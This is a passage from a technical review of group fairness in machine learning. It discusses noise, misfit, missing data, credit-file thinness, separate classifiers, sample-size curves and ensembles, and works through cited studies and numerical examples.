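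The third option is to collect another feature. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature increases a group's *C* if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Rescaling or combining existing columns therefore does not increase *C*, although it may help a simple model use them. In the example, a second test with class averages 1 unit apart would raise the unprivileged group's *C* to 1.25 and reduce its lowest possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

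The paper also argues that fairness and accuracy do not really conflict, because one can always construct "ideal" data on which the fair rule is also the most accurate. For the exam, this means assuming that the unprivileged group's unqualified candidates would average 0 instead of 1 on an unbiased test. The theorem shows that such data are mathematically possible, but it gives no reason to think a better exam would produce them.

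### How records come to be less informative

In medicine, the differences often begin with the measurements. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, give the example of chest X-rays, where breast tissue partly obscures women's lungs. Abdominal ultrasound scans and electrical recordings of muscle activity are poorer in obese patients. Different groups may also be scanned at different stages of disease, or attend clinics with different equipment.

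Other differences come from unrecorded causes of the outcome. Hormone levels matter for many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so a dataset without them omits more of what determines women's outcomes. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, which can make each one harder to predict.

A column may also be a proxy for something that is hard to measure directly. For example, the number of past hospital visits partly indicates how ill a person is, but it is a worse indicator in a group that struggles to get appointments. The column carries less information about that group's health, even though it is complete and accurate for everyone.

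Petersen and colleagues also discuss a 2020 experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained chest X-ray classifiers on different mixtures of men and women. For some conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men. The difference was greater when half the training images were of women. No condition clearly showed the reverse pattern.

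Under-representation can't explain a gap that persists when every training image is of a woman. Petersen and colleagues infer that these conditions are intrinsically harder to detect in women, and breast tissue is a plausible reason. But the training set was still finite, so the network's predictions for women could also have had higher variance, and it may not have learned the best rule for them. Training on more images of women would show where the error for women levels off, though adding a second view of the chest would test Petersen and colleagues' explanation more directly.

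Their example of overcoming task difficulty comes from dermatology. Daneshjou and colleagues took classifiers of skin disease and greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours by training them further on images with biopsy-confirmed labels. But this improvement suggests a cause other than task difficulty. The classifiers' input was still a photograph, so the part of the gap that disappeared must have come from misfit, variance or faulty labels rather than noise.

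### Gaps in the records

A group's records can also be less informative because entries are missing. Software often fills in missing entries with guesses, a step called imputation. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* points out that imputation's effect on fairness has received little attention in medicine, even though the amount of missing data may differ between patient groups.

Wang and colleagues divide discrimination into an "epistemic" part, which comes from building the model, and an "aleatoric" part, which is unavoidable. They tested how the aleatoric part changes when some groups' records have more gaps than others'. They measured it by a frontier, which shows the best possible accuracy at each limit on differences between groups.

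The researchers erased entries at random from the Adult income data and the COMPAS reoffending data. They removed 10% of the entries for men and white defendants, and 10%, 50% or 70% of the entries for women and Black defendants. They then replaced each missing entry with the most common value in its column and estimated the frontier again. The more they erased, the further the frontier and the accuracy of the fairness method they tested fell. The method could still narrow the gap between groups, but doing so greatly reduced overall accuracy.

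Some of this loss comes from the imputation, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a property of the data that no model can overcome. The imputation fills each missing entry with the most common value, so a model can't distinguish it from a genuine one. An extra column marking the missing entries would let a flexible model give the filled-in values less weight, which could raise the frontier for the same erased data.

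They found that fairness methods come close to the frontier when trained and tested on the same full dataset, a setup they chose to exclude sampling error. The result therefore concerns misfit. On new people, these methods would also make errors due to variance.

### Equal measurement error, unequal loss

One group can have higher error even when the measurements are equally noisy for everyone. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show this for linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a straight line. They assume unlimited data, correct outcomes and a single true rule for both groups, with random error in the recorded features as the only flaw.

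This error makes the fitted line flatter than the true one. People with very high recorded scores were probably lucky on the day, so the best prediction for them is closer to the average than it would be if their scores were exact. If the true feature has variance *V* across the whole population and the measurement error has variance *U*, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by *V*/(*V* + *U*). The flatter line moves predictions towards the overall average, which reduces accuracy most for people far from it.

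In Khani and Liang's example, the outcome equals the true feature, and the measurement error has variance 1 in both groups. The true feature has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in the larger group, which makes up two-thirds of the population, and mean 4 and variance 1 in the smaller group. The fitted slope is 8/11, or about 0.73, instead of 1. On average, the fitted line overestimates the outcome by 0.27 for the larger group and underestimates it by 0.55 for the smaller one.

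| Model | Squared error, larger group | Squared error, smaller group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| Same slope, separate intercepts | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Separate line for each group | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

The first two rows follow from Khani and Liang's formulas, and the third from fitting each group separately. If the features are normally distributed, no model, however complex, can do better than the third row. So 0.17 of the original gap is noise and 0.09 is misfit. The noise is lower in the larger group because its members are more alike, so the group average is a fairly good prediction even without a measurement.

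Using group membership reduces both groups' errors, but with separate intercepts, two people with the same true feature receive predictions that differ by 1.8 on average if they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang call this a counterfactual loss discrepancy.

For the single line, the gap in squared error between the smaller and the larger group is

*λ*² × [(difference in variances) + (difference in population shares) × (difference in averages)²]

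where *λ* is *U*/(*V* + *U*), the share of the recorded variance that is measurement error. The formula matters for balanced data. If the groups are the same size, the second term is zero, and the group with the greater spread has the higher error.

Khani and Liang also added random error to the features of real datasets and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. In records of crime in 1,994 American communities, where the groups defined by race differ in both averages and variances, the gap in squared error grew as they added more error. In records of 20,798 law students, the gap between men and women, who have similar averages and variances, did not grow. The gap between white and non-white students grew only when the model did not receive race as an input. This fits the formula, because 86% of the students were white. Khani and Liang suggest measuring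 features repeatedly to estimate the measurement error and correct for it.

The predictions so far have been numerical. When a decision depends on a cutoff, the effect of noise also depends on whether the decision-maker allows for it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives formulas for groups with equal true quality but different measurement noise. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff is one standard deviation above average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. If the decision-maker uses raw scores, 18.6% of A and 24.0% of B are selected, because greater noise pushes more of B's members above a high cutoff. But the true quality of those selected from B averages only 0.92 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.29 for A.

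The advantage reverses if the selectors shrink each score towards the average, shrinking less reliable scores more. When they apply the same bar to the adjusted scores, 13.2% of A and 7.9% of B get in. Strong candidates from B lose out because a single unreliable score is not enough to distinguish them.

### Thin credit files

Mortgage lenders face this problem when they judge applicants with short credit histories. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit reports of 50 million American consumers between 2009 and 2017. Nobody can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid their mortgages, so they recorded whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on some other debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

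They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen person who defaulted. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A widely used commercial credit score had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. Its AUC was 0.787 for the lowest-income quarter of applicants and 0.868 for everyone else. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, which puts some people in the wrong group and probably makes the measured gap between minority and non-minority applicants too small.

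To find out whether a better model would help, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, 23% of whom belonged to minorities. One was a logistic regression that used 35 features. The other was XGBoost, a more flexible model that combines many small decision trees, and it used 219 features.

| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
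| XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Training a separate model for each group, or weighting the groups equally, hardly changes the gap. Separate models would have narrowed it if the groups needed different rules, and equal weighting would have narrowed it if the majority had dominated training. Blattner and Nelson conclude that the problem lies in the data and that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix it.

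That conclusion about the gap is fair, at least for these features. But minority applicants did gain from the flexible model. Their AUC rose from 0.786 to 0.840, slightly above the logistic regression's AUC for everyone else. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of greater flexibility from that of the additional features.

Much of the problem comes from files that contain very little. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also make a file less informative about the future. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Group differences in the mix of file types accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

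The rest of the gap is mostly among people who have never defaulted. In short files with no past default, AUC was 0.827 for non-minority and 0.752 for minority applicants. In short files with a serious default, it was 0.688 and 0.665. This may be because minority applicants borrow more from lenders who don't report defaults to the main credit bureaus, although adding payday loan records to the models did not reduce the gap. Another possible explanation is that minority households have less stable incomes, so more of their defaults result from events that happen after they apply.

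To study how this affects borrowers, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender who weighs the credit score against other evidence. They estimate that the error in the score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the score equally precise for both groups would raise the minority approval rate from 37.4% to 45.4% and cut the gap in approvals from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. It would raise approvals for low-income applicants by only 0.8 points. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including normally distributed risk and perfect competition between lenders. The problem may also perpetuate itself, since people who can't get loans can't build up the history that would make their scores more accurate.

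### Does unequal noise mean that no model can help?

The credit results invite a general argument that larger models are no remedy for a gap caused by noise. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. For given features and labels, no model can have an error below the noise.
2. Noise is higher in group B than in group A.
3. Existing models are already close to the noise level in both groups.
4. Any new model would receive the same features.

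It follows that a new model can't improve predictions much for group B, and can close the gap only by making predictions worse for group A. The logic is sound, and the first premise is true by definition for total error, but the other premises are claims about a particular dataset.

Unequal noise is plausible in many cases but hard to establish. Chen and colleagues' estimates for the census data differed several-fold depending on the method. Even where noise clearly differs, existing models may have much more error than the noise makes unavoidable. In the blood test example, suppose a poor model has an error of 16% in group A and 40% in group B. A better one could reduce B's error to 31% while A's stays the same, which would narrow the gap from 24 points to 15. Noise also makes such avoidable error more likely. In the shared linear predictor that *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*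 analyses, noisier outcomes in either group add to the estimation error for both.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because noise depends on which features the model receives. Many columns summarize richer records. For example, a count of late payments summarizes a dated history, and a diagnosis code summarizes a doctor's notes. Summarizing can lose information about the outcome but can't add any, so noise is never higher given the full record than given the summary, and it may be much lower. A simple model can do little with raw text or images, whereas a large neural network can often learn from them. Replacing a small model on summary columns with a large one on raw records can therefore remove error that was noise for the small model. The richer features lower the minimum achievable error, and the added capacity lets the model use those features.

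But lowering the noise for everyone doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The next table shows the lowest possible error in each group with a second, independent test added to the blood test example.

| Second test | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points |
| Class averages 1 unit apart in both groups | 13.2% | 24.0% | 10.8 points |
| 1.73 units apart in B, uninformative in A | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
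| 2 units apart in A, uninformative in B | 7.9% | 30.9% | 23.0 points |

The last row describes a real risk in lending. A model that read every transaction would learn a lot about people with ten accounts and 20 years of history, but less about someone with one new credit card, whose complete record is still short. For that borrower, rent or utility payments might be more informative, if they are on record. With chest X-rays, the network already receives the whole image, so a larger network can't recover anything that breast tissue has hidden completely. If a borrower defaults because they lost their job a year after applying, even a complete record of their past may have contained no sign of the job loss.

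## When one group needs a different or more complicated rule

The case for a more complex model is strongest when the problem is misfit, meaning the features contain enough information about everyone but a simple model can't express the rule that one group needs.

### One feature, two rules

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, *x*, whose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both groups. In group A, the majority, people are positive when *x* is above 0. In group B, they are positive when *x* is above 0.5 or below −0.5. A blood measurement might behave like this if high values indicate illness in one group and both high and low values indicate it in the other. Together, *x* and the group determine the label, so there is no noise.

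| Model | Receives the group? | Error, group A | Error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone, at 0 | No | 0% | 50% |
| A cutoff that shifts with the group | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| Small decision tree | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Most accurate model of any capacity | No | 0% | 50% |

The single cutoff misclassifies members of B between 0 and 0.5 as positive and those below −0.5 as negative. Each of these intervals is a quarter of the range. A linear model that receives the group as an extra input can move the cutoff for B to 0.5, which removes the false positives, but it still misclassifies everyone in B below −0.5. A decision tree with five leaves can check the group first and then apply the right cutoffs, so it makes no mistakes.

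The last row matters most because a group-blind neural network of any size must give the same answer to everyone with *x* = 0.3, although members of A with that value are positive and members of B are negative. The two rules conflict on half the range, and a model trained to minimize mistakes follows the majority's rule there. More capacity helps only if the inputs distinguish the groups where their rules differ. All of B's error here is a kind of misfit that Than's model-class theorem does not cover.

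Balanced data would stop training from favoring A's rule, but it would not resolve the conflict. Where the rules disagree, any answer is right for one group and wrong for the other, so a group-blind model's two error rates always add up to at least 50 percentage points. The linear model with a shifting cutoff, by contrast, has a 25% error rate on B and none on A, whatever the groups' sizes. B is harder for that model because its rule is more complicated.

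Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, proved a general version of this limit. They compared the best group-blind classifier with the best pair of separate classifiers, allowing functions of any complexity, and scored each option by its avoidable error in the worse-served group. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the group-blind classifier is worse by half the average disagreement between the groups' rules. In the example, its worst-group error is therefore at least 25%, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model. A single cutoff of 0.5 for everyone already reaches this limit, but only by raising A's error from 0 to 25%.

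### When other features reveal the group

Most real datasets have more columns, some of which indicate group membership. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also consider the extreme case in which the two groups have no feature values in common. A sufficiently flexible group-blind model can then apply each group's rule to that group's members, so separate classifiers offer no advantage.

Partial information about group membership also helps. If the example has a second feature that indicates the correct group for 90% of people in each group, and the groups are equally large, a flexible group-blind model can apply the rule of whichever group the feature indicates. It then errs only when the feature is wrong and the rules conflict, which happens 5% of the time in each group. A linear model can only use the second feature to shift the cutoff, and its error is 2.5% for A and 27.5% for B. Switching from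 the linear model to the flexible one removes the gap, though A's error rises from 2.5% to 5%.

This stops working when B is small enough. If A makes up 95% of the population, A's members outnumber B's by about two to one even among people whose second feature suggests they belong to B. The most accurate group-blind rule then ignores that feature, and B's error returns to 50%.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes a method that learns how to divide people without using demographic data and trains a separate classifier for each subset. It reports better fairness and accuracy than methods that used demographic data. But if the division depends only on the features, the system is still a group-blind classifier, and the same limit applies. In the example where *x* is the only feature, dividing people by *x* would not help, because both groups include people with every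 value of *x*.

### How a shared model favours the majority's rule

In linear regression, group size can strongly affect how well a model fits each group. Suppose the outcome rises with a feature in group A, with a slope of 1, and falls with it in group B, with a slope of −1. The feature has the same distribution in both groups and averages zero. A single line fitted to everyone has a slope equal to the average of the two, weighted by group size. If A is 90% of the data, the slope is 0.8, which is off by 0.2 for A and by 1.8 for B. The squared error this adds grows with the square of the difference, so it is 81 times as large for B. Giving each group its own intercept doesn't help, because the groups differ in slope. Gupta and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the majority".

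A line fitted to both groups can predict poorly for one of them even if a single curved rule is right for both. Chen and colleagues point out that linear models approximate curved patterns well only in small regions. The line will tend to fit the region that contains most of the data, so its predictions will be worse for a group whose members mostly fall elsewhere.

A more flexible model may be able to express B's rule and still not learn it, because of regularization. This is a penalty on large parameters that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns. Suppose a linear model consists of a shared rule, which has settled on A's, and a correction for B whose true size is 1. With *n* examples from B and a common penalty called ridge, the learned correction is

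*n* / (*n* + *λ*)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. (This ignores noise and assumes that the feature's average square is 1.) If *λ* is 100, the model learns 90% of the correction from 900 examples but only half of it from 100. The penalty is the same in both cases, but a smaller group contributes less error to outweigh it. Another common penalty, lasso, can remove the correction altogether.

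Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts film ratings with one parameter for each actor. Regularization may shrink the parameters more for actors with few films, so their better-known co-stars get too much credit for a film. Chen and colleagues warn that regularization can make a model fit one group worse and isn't guaranteed to preserve fairness. But regularization also limits variance, which tends to be highest where examples are few, so weakening it can make predictions for those cases less stable.

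### Simplification under a common rule

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that simple models can harm a disadvantaged group even if the same rule is right for everyone. They consider a decision-maker, such as a college, that ranks applicants by a score and admits the top share. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. An applicant's true quality depends only on their features. Once these are known, group membership makes no difference.
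2. Group D is disadvantaged relative to group A at every level. Of any two combinations of features, the one with the higher quality has more members of A for each member of D.
3. The average qualities of different sets of applicants never coincide by accident.
4. The simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average quality as their score, and at least one cell mixes applicants of different quality.

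By the theorem, every such model has an alternative that does at least as well at every admission rate, both on the average quality of those admitted and on the share of them who come from D. At some admission rate, the alternative does strictly better on both.

In a version of their example with specific numbers, applicants are split evenly between groups A and D and take two tests. Applicants who pass both have a quality of 1, and everyone else has a quality close to 0. In group A, 90% pass the first test and 80% pass the second, independently. In group D, the rates are 10% and 20%. A simple model that uses only the first test puts everyone who passes it in one cell, with an average quality of 0.74. Members of D make up 10% of this cell.

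Under the better rule, the college first admits the members of D who passed both tests, who are 1% of all applicants. If it admits 10% of applicants overall, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.76, and D's share of places rises from 10% to 17%.

This rule uses the second test only for members of D, so it ranks them above members of A with identical results. A college that simply used both tests for everyone would get a different outcome. If it admitted exactly those who passed both, 37% of applicants would get in and all would be good, but only 2.7% of those admitted would come from D. At the same admission rate, the first test alone gives D 10% of the places. The theorem proves that a fairer and more accurate rule exists, but it gives no reason to expect that training a larger model for accuracy will find it.

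Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem supports richer models more directly. Adding group membership to a simple model that ignores it raises the average quality of those admitted but lowers D's share. In the example, applicants who pass the first test average 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group D, so a college that sees only this test and cares only about quality would rank all the passing applicants from A ahead of those from D. If the college saw both test results, knowing the group would not improve its choices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers relied more on race once they knew less about each applicant.

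In both theorems, equity means the share of places that go to D, not the size of error gaps. The theorems also assume that quality doesn't depend on the group, which excludes the threshold example, where the two groups need different rules. They don't cover linear models, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave as an open question. A lower average quality in D is not enough for the results to hold. In their counterexample, D has the lower average (0.174 against 0.182) but more of the best applicants, and one simple model can't be improved in the required sense. The theorems also treat each cell's average quality as known. In practice the college would have to estimate it, and the estimates would be less reliable for smaller cells.

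### Separate classifiers for each group

The most direct way to give each group its own rule is to train a separate classifier for it. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) defines the "cost of coupling" as the largest amount, over all possible populations, by which the error of the best single model can exceed that of the best separate models of the same type. It is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, even when the single model has group membership as an input.

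For linear models, the proof uses a feature whose meaning is reversed in the second group. For trees, it uses a pattern that a small tree can compute within each group, but a single tree covering both groups needs twice as many leaves. Training separate classifiers is therefore one way to add capacity. A single tree of unlimited size can contain a different rule for each group, so training separate trees has no advantage over it. These examples are worst cases and don't show how often real groups need such different rules.

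Group-aware models can also be unlawful. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid weighting attributes differently by demographic group in tasks such as hiring. But Wang, Hsu and colleagues write that US credit law allows lenders to consider an applicant's age if they do so fairly.

The main statistical drawback of separate classifiers is that each one learns from fewer people. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups, which they attribute to the smaller samples. The groups' rules were presumably similar enough that having fewer examples reduced each classifier's accuracy more than a tailored rule improved it.

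Dwork and colleagues reduce this cost by letting each group's classifier also learn from the other groups' examples, at a lower weight. According to their error bound, a group should ignore the others entirely only if it has at least

(2/Δ²) × log(2*M*/*δ*)

examples. Here *M* is the number of rules the model can express, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Δ is the most by which the advantage of one rule over another can differ between groups. With a million rules, a *δ* of 5% and a Δ of 0.1, the threshold is about 3,500 examples. If the groups differ twice as much, it falls to about 900. A more flexible model raises the threshold, though only slowly.

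They tested the method with linear regression on 45 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no column in place of a demographic group. It reduced error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Without the borrowed examples, separate models did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a single model that had the group as an input. The score was the average of the two groups' errors, so these results don't show whether the gaps between groups narrowed.

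Dwork and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognize suits in photographs, using 462 images of men in suits and only 44 of women. The shared classifier ranked a woman in a tuxedo among the ten women most likely to be wearing a suit, but the separate classifier did not. Adding gender as an input to the shared classifier did not change its top ten. That input adds the same amount to every woman's score, so it can't by itself change their order. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and both approaches were 94.5% accurate.

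More recent results on medical images are mixed. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on all groups, then fitted a separate linear classifier for each group to the network's learned features. The table compares this method with the ordinary shared model, using AUC on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three runs.

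| Task and grouping | Worst-group AUC, shared | Worst-group AUC, separate | Gap, shared | Gap, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, by gender | 80.5 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Glaucoma, by race | 78.1 | 80.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 81.5 | 81.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays, by race | 81.7 | 81.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Skin cancer, by gender | 82.8 | 82.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Skin cancer, by age | 75.1 | 73.7 | 13.1 | 14.7 |

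Separate classifiers helped most on the glaucoma data, which has equal numbers from three racial groups and nearly equal numbers of men and women. They made results worse on the skin cancer data, where the groups are unequal in size. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to this imbalance. That fits the small-sample explanation, but the datasets also differ in disease and image type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. On the glaucoma data split by race, the gap widened even though the worst-served group improved, because the best-served group improved more.

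Their own method also trains the network to represent each group differently, then uses held-out data to choose between the specialized model and the shared one for each group. This raised worst-group AUC in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. In one of the three glaucoma runs split by gender, however, the method kept the shared model for a group on which the specialized one performed better in the test set. Its average worst-group AUC on that task was 81.2, three points below the plain separate classifiers.

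## How many examples each group needs

A separate classifier can fail because its group supplies too few examples, and how many are enough differs between groups. A group's learning curve is its test error plotted against its number of training examples, *n*, and it often roughly follows a power law:

*error* = *c* + *a* × *n*^−*b*

Chen, Johansson and Sontag fitted this curve to the census records and book reviews. The constant *c* is the error that remains however many examples are added, and it comes from noise and the model's misfit to the data. The other term is mostly variance, and the exponent *b* sets how fast it shrinks as examples are added. Halving that term takes four times as many examples if *b* is 0.5, and 16 times as many if *b* is 0.25.

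In the invented example below, group A has *c* = 0.05, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Group B differs from A either in its slope (*b* = 0.25) or in its floor (*c* = 0.15).

| Examples per group | Group A | Group B, flatter slope | Group B, higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 36.6% | 25.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

At 10,000 examples the two versions of B look almost the same. With a hundred times more data, the gap falls from 9 points to 3 in the first case and stays at 10 in the second. A researcher who has measured the gap at only one sample size can't tell which case applies. With the flatter slope, B needs 10,000 examples to match the error A reaches with 100, and 100 million to match the error A reaches with 10,000.

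### Why one group needs more than another

In the earlier example with a single feature *x*, group A's rule had one cutoff and group B's had two. Suppose a learner is given the number of cutoffs and places each one midway between the nearest examples on either side. Each cutoff adds an average error of about 1/(2*n*). With *n* = 50 examples per group, the error is about 1% for A and 2% for B, so B needs about twice as many examples to match A.

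More varied features have a similar effect. Suppose group A contains 10 equally common types of people and group B contains 100, and knowing one type's label doesn't help predict another's. After 50 examples from each group, a learner that memorizes the labels of the types it has seen and guesses the rest has an expected error of 0.3% on A and 30% on B. B needs about 520 examples to reach A's error.

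A more flexible model needs more examples from every group. In linear regression with *d* parameters and *n* examples, variance adds roughly *s*² × *d*/*n* to the squared error when *n* is much larger than *d*, where *s*² is the noise variance. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs ten times as many examples to keep the variance the same.

For yes-or-no classifiers, theorists often measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for A's kind of rule in the cutoff example and 2 for B's. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, considers a single predictor that must do nearly as well on every group as the best rule in a class does on that group. In the worst case, this takes on the order of

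(*d_G* + *d_H*)/*ε*²

examples, where *d_H* is the VC dimension of the rules, *d_G* is that of the collection of groups, and *ε* is the permitted excess error. Okoroafor proves that no learner can do with fewer, even with unlimited computing power. But *ε* weights each group's error by the group's size. An *ε* of one percentage point allows 10 points of excess error in a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

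When each group has some rule in the class that makes no errors on it, *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) bounds each group's error rate using the expected number of examples from that group, rather than the total. The guarantee also depends on when the group to test is chosen, because an auditor who chooses it after the training sample is drawn can pick whichever people the sample missed. If the choice does not depend on the sample, the method in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) has an error that falls in proportion to 1/*n*. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) proves that a guarantee for all groups at once can require an extra logarithmic factor.

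### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Examples from one group can also help another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, allow for this by adding a term for the total number of examples, *n*, to the term for the group's own, *n_g*:

*error* = *σ*² × *n_g*^−*p* + *τ*² × *n*^−*q* + *δ*

If each group has its own *σ* but *p* is the same for all, the mix that minimizes average error across the population gives each group a share of the training data proportional to

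(*population share* × *σ*²)^(1/(*p*+1))

Suppose *p* is 1 and a minority makes up 10% of the population. The minority should supply 25% of the examples if its *σ*² equals the majority's, and 40% if its *σ*² is four times as large. So even someone who cares only about average accuracy should collect more than a proportional share from the minority. The floor *δ* does not appear in the formula because extra examples can't lower it, so a group that is harder only because of noise gets no extra share.

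Rolf and colleagues varied the groups' shares of a fixed-size training set in five datasets, including skin lesions, book reviews and the Adult census records. Average error changed little across the middle of the range of shares, but the errors of individual groups could change considerably. For skin lesions, average error rose sharply once less than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 or over. Giving more weight to a scarce group's examples helped less than using a better mix of examples.

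The fitted curves are too unstable to be a precise guide. In one test, researchers drew ten pilot samples of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, and used each sample to choose the mix of genres for a larger training set. For a set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across the pilots. The recommended mixes still gave a lower worst-group error on average than equal shares or population shares.

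### When balanced data is not the best mix

In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) studied how the best mix of groups changes when one group is harder to learn. They trained small neural networks to tell healthy patients from diseased ones, using artificial data for men and women. They made the task harder for women either by flipping the labels of up to 50% of them at random, or by rotating the boundary between healthy and diseased women by up to 45 degrees while the men's stayed horizontal. Rotating the boundary is closer to misfit, because they trained with a lasso penalty that made a slanted boundary harder to learn.

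When no labels were flipped, training data with equal shares of women and men gave the smallest gap. As Claucich and colleagues flipped more of the women's labels, the share of women that minimized the gap rose, in some cases to about 80%. With 25% of the women's labels flipped, the gap was 1.3 points smaller with balanced data than with 80% women, but with 40% flipped, it was 10.6 points smaller with 80% women. In the rotation experiment, a training set with 60% women gave a smaller gap and higher accuracy for women than a balanced one.

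They then fine-tuned larger image networks on two real datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the networks had to recognize blond hair. They were less accurate on men even when the training data had equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women. Raising the share of men to 80% narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and increased overall accuracy by 0.45%. If that means 0.45 points on a test set with equal numbers of men and women, accuracy rose by about 2.2 points for men and fell by about 1.3 for women, so part of the narrowing came from doing worse on women. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the networks had to detect cloudy areas in the lungs. With balanced data, they were only slightly less accurate on women, and training on 60% women made the gap smaller.

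In the label-flip experiment, the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy, but the learning curves show that this won't hold in general. Below, 1,000 examples are available in total, and group A's curve is again 0.05 + *n*^−0.5. Group B has either twice the variance (*a* = 2) or a higher floor (*c* = 0.15).

| Why B is harder | Examples from A and B | Error, A | Error, B | Average |
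|---|---|---|---|---|
| More variance | 500 and 500 | 9.5% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| More variance | 200 and 800 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Higher floor | 500 and 500 | 9.5% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Higher floor | 57 and 943 | 18.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Closing the gap lowers average accuracy only slightly when B has more variance. But if B's error has a higher floor, closing the gap requires discarding almost all of A's examples, which nearly doubles A's error and lowers B's by about one point.

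The flips must have affected only the training labels, because in one experiment with 40% flips, the networks reached 78.3% accuracy with almost no gap between the sexes. If disease itself were unpredictable for 40% of women, the test labels would be just as random, and no rule could be right about more than 60% of women.

More data can overcome errors of this kind because most of the labels are still right. If 40% of labels are wrong, the majority label among 11 similar women is wrong 25% of the time, but among 101 it is wrong about 2% of the time. As a rough guide, the number of examples needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2*f*)², where *f* is the share of flipped labels. A group therefore needs four times as many examples if 25% of its labels are flipped, and 25 times as many if 40% are. If 50% are flipped, the labels carry no information, so more data doesn't help.

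The case for giving the harder group a larger share of the training examples therefore holds when labelling is careless, as in hurried diagnoses, but not when the features don't predict the outcome. Claucich and colleagues measure difficulty by the gap between groups under balanced training, which can't distinguish these two causes. They acknowledge that the gap also reflects how varied each group's examples are and the choice of model, and they suggest using cases that several experts have labelled.

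### Averaging many networks

Averaging several networks also reduces variance. Claucich and colleagues trained 20 on the same examples, differing only in their random starting points and the randomness of training. In the experiment with 40% flips and 80% women, accuracy rose from 75.3% for a single network to 78.3% for the average of all 20, and the gap between men and women fell from 1.9 points to about zero. Men gained more because they made up only 20% of the examples, so a single network had classified them less accurately.

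On CelebA with 80% men, averaging several networks raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. On the chest X-rays, women gained 4.4% and overtook men. The gap was smallest with three networks, then widened in women's favour as more were added.

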